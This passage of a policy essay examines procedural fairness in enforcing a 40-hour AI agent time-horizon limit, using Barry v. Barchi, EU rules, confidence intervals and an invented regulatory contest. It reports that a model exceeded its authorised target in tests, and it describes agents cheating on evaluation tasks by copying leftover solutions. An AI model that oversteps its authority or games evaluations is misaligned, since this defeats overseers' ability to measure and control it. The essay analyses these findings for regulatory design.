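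In *Barry v. Barchi*, Justice White held for the majority that the state could suspend a trainer first and hold the hearing later. It needed only probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been negligent. An expert's finding was enough at that stage, "although untested and not beyond error". But after the suspension Barchi was entitled to a prompt hearing, and New York law didn't guarantee one. He could easily have served all 15 days before the state had to prove anything. Justice Brennan and three others, concurring in part, thought the full hearing had to come before the suspension or immediately after it, while the trainer could still avoid serious harm.

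The decision would probably let a regulator enforce the 40-hour rule as soon as it had a result of 41 hours. But a result so close to the limit is weaker evidence than a drug in a urine sample. With the standard error of 0.53 used earlier, a regulator that knew nothing else about the agent could be only 52% sure that its true horizon was above 40 hours. That may be enough for probable cause, but the uncertainty makes a quick hearing more important.

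Article 5(3) of EU Regulation 2026/1755 lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A 41-hour horizon wouldn't show such a risk by itself. However, the regulation sets no maximum length for the order, and the provider has no right to see the file until the Commission notifies it of preliminary findings, so it could lose weeks of sales before seeing the evidence. A legislature that copied this power should add a deadline for the preliminary findings.

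Whether to hold an agent back during a contest depends on which mistake would do more harm. Let p be the probability that the agent is really over the limit, R the expected harm from a week of wrongly leaving it on sale, and W the loss from a week of wrongly holding it back. Holding it back is better if:

pR > (1 − p)W

At 41 hours p is 52%, so the regulator should hold the agent back if R is more than about 93% of W. At 80 hours p is 90%, and the threshold for R falls to about a tenth of W.

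The firm can estimate much of W from its sales. Delay also makes its product less competitive, because at the recent pace the horizons of rival agents would grow about 30% in six weeks. R is much harder to estimate, and the time horizon is a poor guide to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Judged by horizon, however, GPT-6 Astra might need a licence because it can finish week-long tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt at METR's lowest figure for it, 11.3 hours. A regulator deciding on an interim limit should consider such test results as well as the horizon.

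It should also consider whether the firm could undo a release. A firm that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off after losing a contest, but nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. A reasonable interim limit would forbid the firm from releasing the weights or selling the agent to new customers, but let existing customers keep using it while the firm logs what the agent does. The limit should lapse if the regulator misses one of its deadlines. A complete ban would need separate evidence of danger.

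### Who must prove what

New York presumed that a trainer was responsible for a drugged horse unless he showed otherwise. The Supreme Court accepted this because the rules required trainers to guard their horses. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the EU AI Act's procedure for models with systemic risk, which also puts the burden of proof on the firm. A provider whose model meets the Act's condition for high-impact capabilities can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the provider can't demonstrate this, the model is still classified as having systemic risk.

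Both rules put the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. Barchi knew who had been near his horse, and a provider knows its own model. Under the 40-hour rule, the regulator holds the tasks, the scoring programs and the timing records, so it should have to prove they are sound. The firm should have to prove facts about its own agent, such as a bug in the version it supplied.

Human completion times are one example of why this matters. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in METR's 228-task suite have lengths based on an expert's estimate because usable timings were missing. A firm that had to disprove such an estimate would have to pay people to do a task that it isn't allowed to see. The regulator can time people on the task or explain its estimate.

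The regulator will object that it can't defend every task in every contest. The statute could presume that the published result is correct until the firm gives a specific reason to doubt a task that could change the outcome. The regulator would then have to show that the task is sound or recalculate the horizon without it. A firm couldn't challenge all the long tasks at once, because it would need a reason from the published data to doubt each one.

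### How wide an interval can bind

A rule that uses the central estimate asks whether the agent is more likely than not to be over the limit, provided the errors are symmetrical in log hours. This resembles the ordinary standard of proof in a civil case. A rule that uses the lower end of the 95% interval asks for 97.5% confidence. With a standard error of 0.53, the duty would then begin at an estimate of:

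40 × e^(1.96 × 0.53) ≈ 113 hours

A legislature could also choose something in between, such as 75% confidence:

| Confidence required | Estimate at which the duty begins | 30-hour agent wrongly needs a licence | 80-hour agent escapes | 160-hour agent escapes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (central estimate) | 40 hours | 29% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 57 hours | 11% | 26% | 3% |
| 97.5% (lower end) | 113 hours | 0.6% | 74% | 26% |

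The lower-end rule almost never imposes the duty on a 30-hour agent, but it exempts about three-quarters of agents with twice the permitted horizon. It would also delay the duty for the leading agents by more than five months if horizons keep growing at the recent pace. A legislature that cares mainly about dangerous agents shouldn't adopt it without lowering the limit.

If every measurement had the same error, a lower-end rule with a limit of about 14 hours would cover the same agents as a central-estimate rule with a limit of 40 hours. The rules differ in effect when some measurements are less precise than others. An agent with the relative uncertainty that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 would need a central estimate of about 91 hours for its lower end to reach 40 hours. With the uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol's result when METR excluded the model's cheating runs, the agent would need about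 218 hours.

A lower-end rule therefore gives firms a reason to make their agents' results erratic. It also favours the strongest agents, because they pass most of the suite and few of its tasks are hard enough to measure their limits. The central estimate avoids both problems, but it can bind a firm even when the measurement is almost meaningless. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 result was "extremely noisy".

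The best compromise is probably to use the central estimate but limit how wide the interval can be. For example, the statute could say that a result doesn't bind if its interval includes 40 hours and the upper end is more than ten times the lower end. The regulator would then have to measure the agent again with more long tasks. It could keep an interim limit in place for a fixed time, since otherwise an agent too strong for the suite to measure precisely would face no limit. The interval's width doesn't matter if the whole interval is above 40 hours.

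The statute also has to specify the kind of work the interval applies to. Nguyen and Fithian define an agent's horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, and the suite is a sample from that distribution. A regulator can therefore be 75% confident only that an agent is over the limit on a particular kind of work, not in general.

### How often either side may try again

Article 52 also limits how often a provider can ask for a reassessment. If the European Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, the provider must wait six months before asking for one. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

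This works fairly well when circumstances have changed, for instance because researchers have found that a capability is less dangerous than they thought. It works badly when the original evidence contained a mistake. If a scoring program was already faulty on the day of the test, the Commission could say that no new reason had arisen since. Six months is also a long time to leave a known mistake in place, because at the recent pace horizons would more than triple in that time. The 40-hour rule should let a firm ask for a correction as soon as it finds a fault it couldn't have found earlier, and apply the waiting period only to requests for another measurement.

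A waiting period only slows down a firm that keeps retrying until it gets lucky. If a single result below 40 hours is enough to escape, the 80-hour agent has a 26% chance of escaping within three tests, however far apart they are. Averaging all three results cuts that chance to about 1%.

The same limit should apply to the regulator. Under Article 6(2) of Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on incorrect information or if the model's risks have changed significantly. If nothing limits retesting, a regulator can measure a 30-hour agent three times and have a 65% chance of getting at least one result above 40 hours. It should therefore need a reason to retest an unchanged agent, and should average the new result with the old ones.

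### An invented contest from notice to release

The following case is invented, and its time limits are only examples. With these numbers, every step matters, but most real contests would probably end sooner.

Northgate, an imaginary developer, sells an agent that runs on its own servers. The regulator's suite has thirty 10-hour tasks and thirty 160-hour tasks, all weighted equally, and the agent attempts each six times. It passes 144 of 180 runs on the shorter tasks and 38 of 180 on the longer ones. Its horizon is 41 hours, with an interval from about 22 to 78. The statute uses the central estimate, counts cheating runs as failures, and requires a second test if the first result is between 20 and 80 hours. If the statute used the lower end of the interval instead, there would be no contest, because 22 hours is well below 40.

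On Monday 1 March 2027 the regulator sends Northgate the result and publishes the data package. An interim limit on new customers will start on 17 March, which gives Northgate the same 16 days that Barchi had. Northgate refits the curve without each task in turn and finds that removing any one of seven long tasks would bring the horizon below 40 hours. It finds reasons in the data to doubt three of them: much weaker agents also pass the first, the length of the second is only an estimate, and the regulator's reviewers cleared six suspicious runs on the third. Northgate challenges these three on 8 March, and the regulator adds two long tasks that the agent failed.

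Northgate's three outside experts begin a sealed review of the five tasks on 10 March. They have 21 days, the EU regulation's minimum for a reply. They find that the first challenged task's scoring program accepts unfinished work, so six passes should be failures. The estimated length of the second looks about right. On the third, the agent copied an old solution left among the files, and the experts and the regulator disagree about whether this was cheating. The scoring for one of the two tasks the regulator added rejected correct work in three runs, which should be passes.

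The regulator rescores the runs by 7 April. The agent now has 38 − 6 + 3 = 35 passes on the long tasks and a horizon of 39 hours, or 35 hours if the agent cheated in the six disputed runs. Northgate would win on either figure if the statute relied on one test, but the first result was close enough to the limit to require a second test.

The regulator could have started the retest in March and saved about two weeks. By waiting, it can first check the fresh scoring programs for the fault the experts found, and only then use up the tasks. The schedule allows two weeks for the measurement, in line with METR's practice. On 22 April the retest gives a time horizon of 48 hours. Six of the passes again come from a task with an old solution among its files, and without them the result is 43 hours. The experts spend a week reading this task too.

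The geometric mean of the two tests is now 43 hours if none of the disputed runs were cheating, 41 if those on one task were, and 39 if those on both were. Northgate therefore has to win on both tasks to avoid needing a licence. At a sealed hearing on 10 May, the regulator has to show that the runs were honest, because it controls the instructions and the transcripts. On 24 May the judge rules that only the runs on the second task were cheating, because the instructions for that task told the agent to write its own solution, while those for the first let it use anything it found in the files. The geometric mean is therefore 41 hours, and Northgate needs a licence.

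| Step | Dates | Tasks newly exposed | Horizon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Data package | 1–8 March | None | 41 hours |
| Sealed review | 10–31 March | Five, to three experts | 41 hours until rescored |
| Rescoring | 31 March–7 April | None | 39 or 35 hours |
| Retest | 8–22 April | Sixty, to Northgate's servers | Average of 43, 41 or 39 hours |
| Second sealed review | 22–29 April | One, to the same experts | Unchanged |
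| Judge | 29 April–24 May | None, since the experts have already read both tasks | 41 hours |

The contest has taken 12 weeks, and the interim limit has lasted 68 days. A court applying *Barchi* might find that too slow for a complete ban but would have less reason to object to a limit that let Northgate keep its customers. Outsiders have read six of the 120 tasks. If the regulator had to replace all six, timing people on the new ones would cost about $384,000, at the earlier estimate of $64,000 each.

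The regulator then retires a quarter of the original long tasks every three months. On 1 December it publishes one of the seven tasks that could have changed the first result, which Northgate had no reason to challenge in March. Northgate's engineers read it and find that the task's scoring program accepted incomplete work in four runs. The first result falls to 37 hours and the average to 39.7, so the agent should not have needed a licence. Northgate gets its fees back nine months after the notice, by which time the horizons of the leading agents have grown nearly sixfold.
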